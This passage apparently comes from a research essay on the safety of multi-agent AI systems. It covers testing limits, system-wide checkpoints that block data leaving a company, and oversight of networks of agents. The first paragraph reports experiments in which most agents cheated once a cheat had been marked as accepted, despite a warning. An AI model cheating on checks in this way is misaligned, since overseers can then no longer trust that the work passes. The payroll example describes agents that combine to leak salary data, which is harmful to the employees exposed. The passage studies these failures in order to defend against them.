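Timing can also decide whether a measure works. In Vaid's experiments, an honest agent's warning held cheating to 20% when the cheat was not labelled in the record. Once the cheat had been marked as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite the same warning. Vaid suggests accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. That would help where someone can write such tests, but they are difficult to write for a failure that nobody can recognise.

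System-level tests have the same basic weakness as tests of a single model, and they have more conditions to cover. The experiments on words and opinions suggest that the number of agents and their starting positions can change the result, and Vaid's experiments suggest that a sentence in the instructions can too. Ten models form 120 possible groups of three, and each group would need further tests to cover different tasks, roles and numbers of copies. Formal guarantees do not yet cover such systems, since the safety bound for Scientist AI applies to a single predictor.

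Hard limits on the whole system are more promising, because they can hold however the parts combine. If a company's agents can send data outside only through one checkpoint, the checkpoint can block salary data without anyone listing the combinations that might leak it. This approach is close to information-flow control, applied at the edge of the system instead of at each agent's tools. Someone still has to decide what the checkpoint blocks, and a stricter checkpoint stops more legitimate work.

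The limit also depends on where the system ends. Wibowo and Polyzos describe an emerging network in which agents from different developers find one another and work together, and they call for shared rules on registration, vetting and oversight. Without such rules, nobody would have the full list of capabilities that Spera's check requires, or the authority to impose a limit on the whole network. The company in the payroll example could test every combination of its own agents and still miss the unsafe one, because the agent that can post publicly belongs to a supplier.
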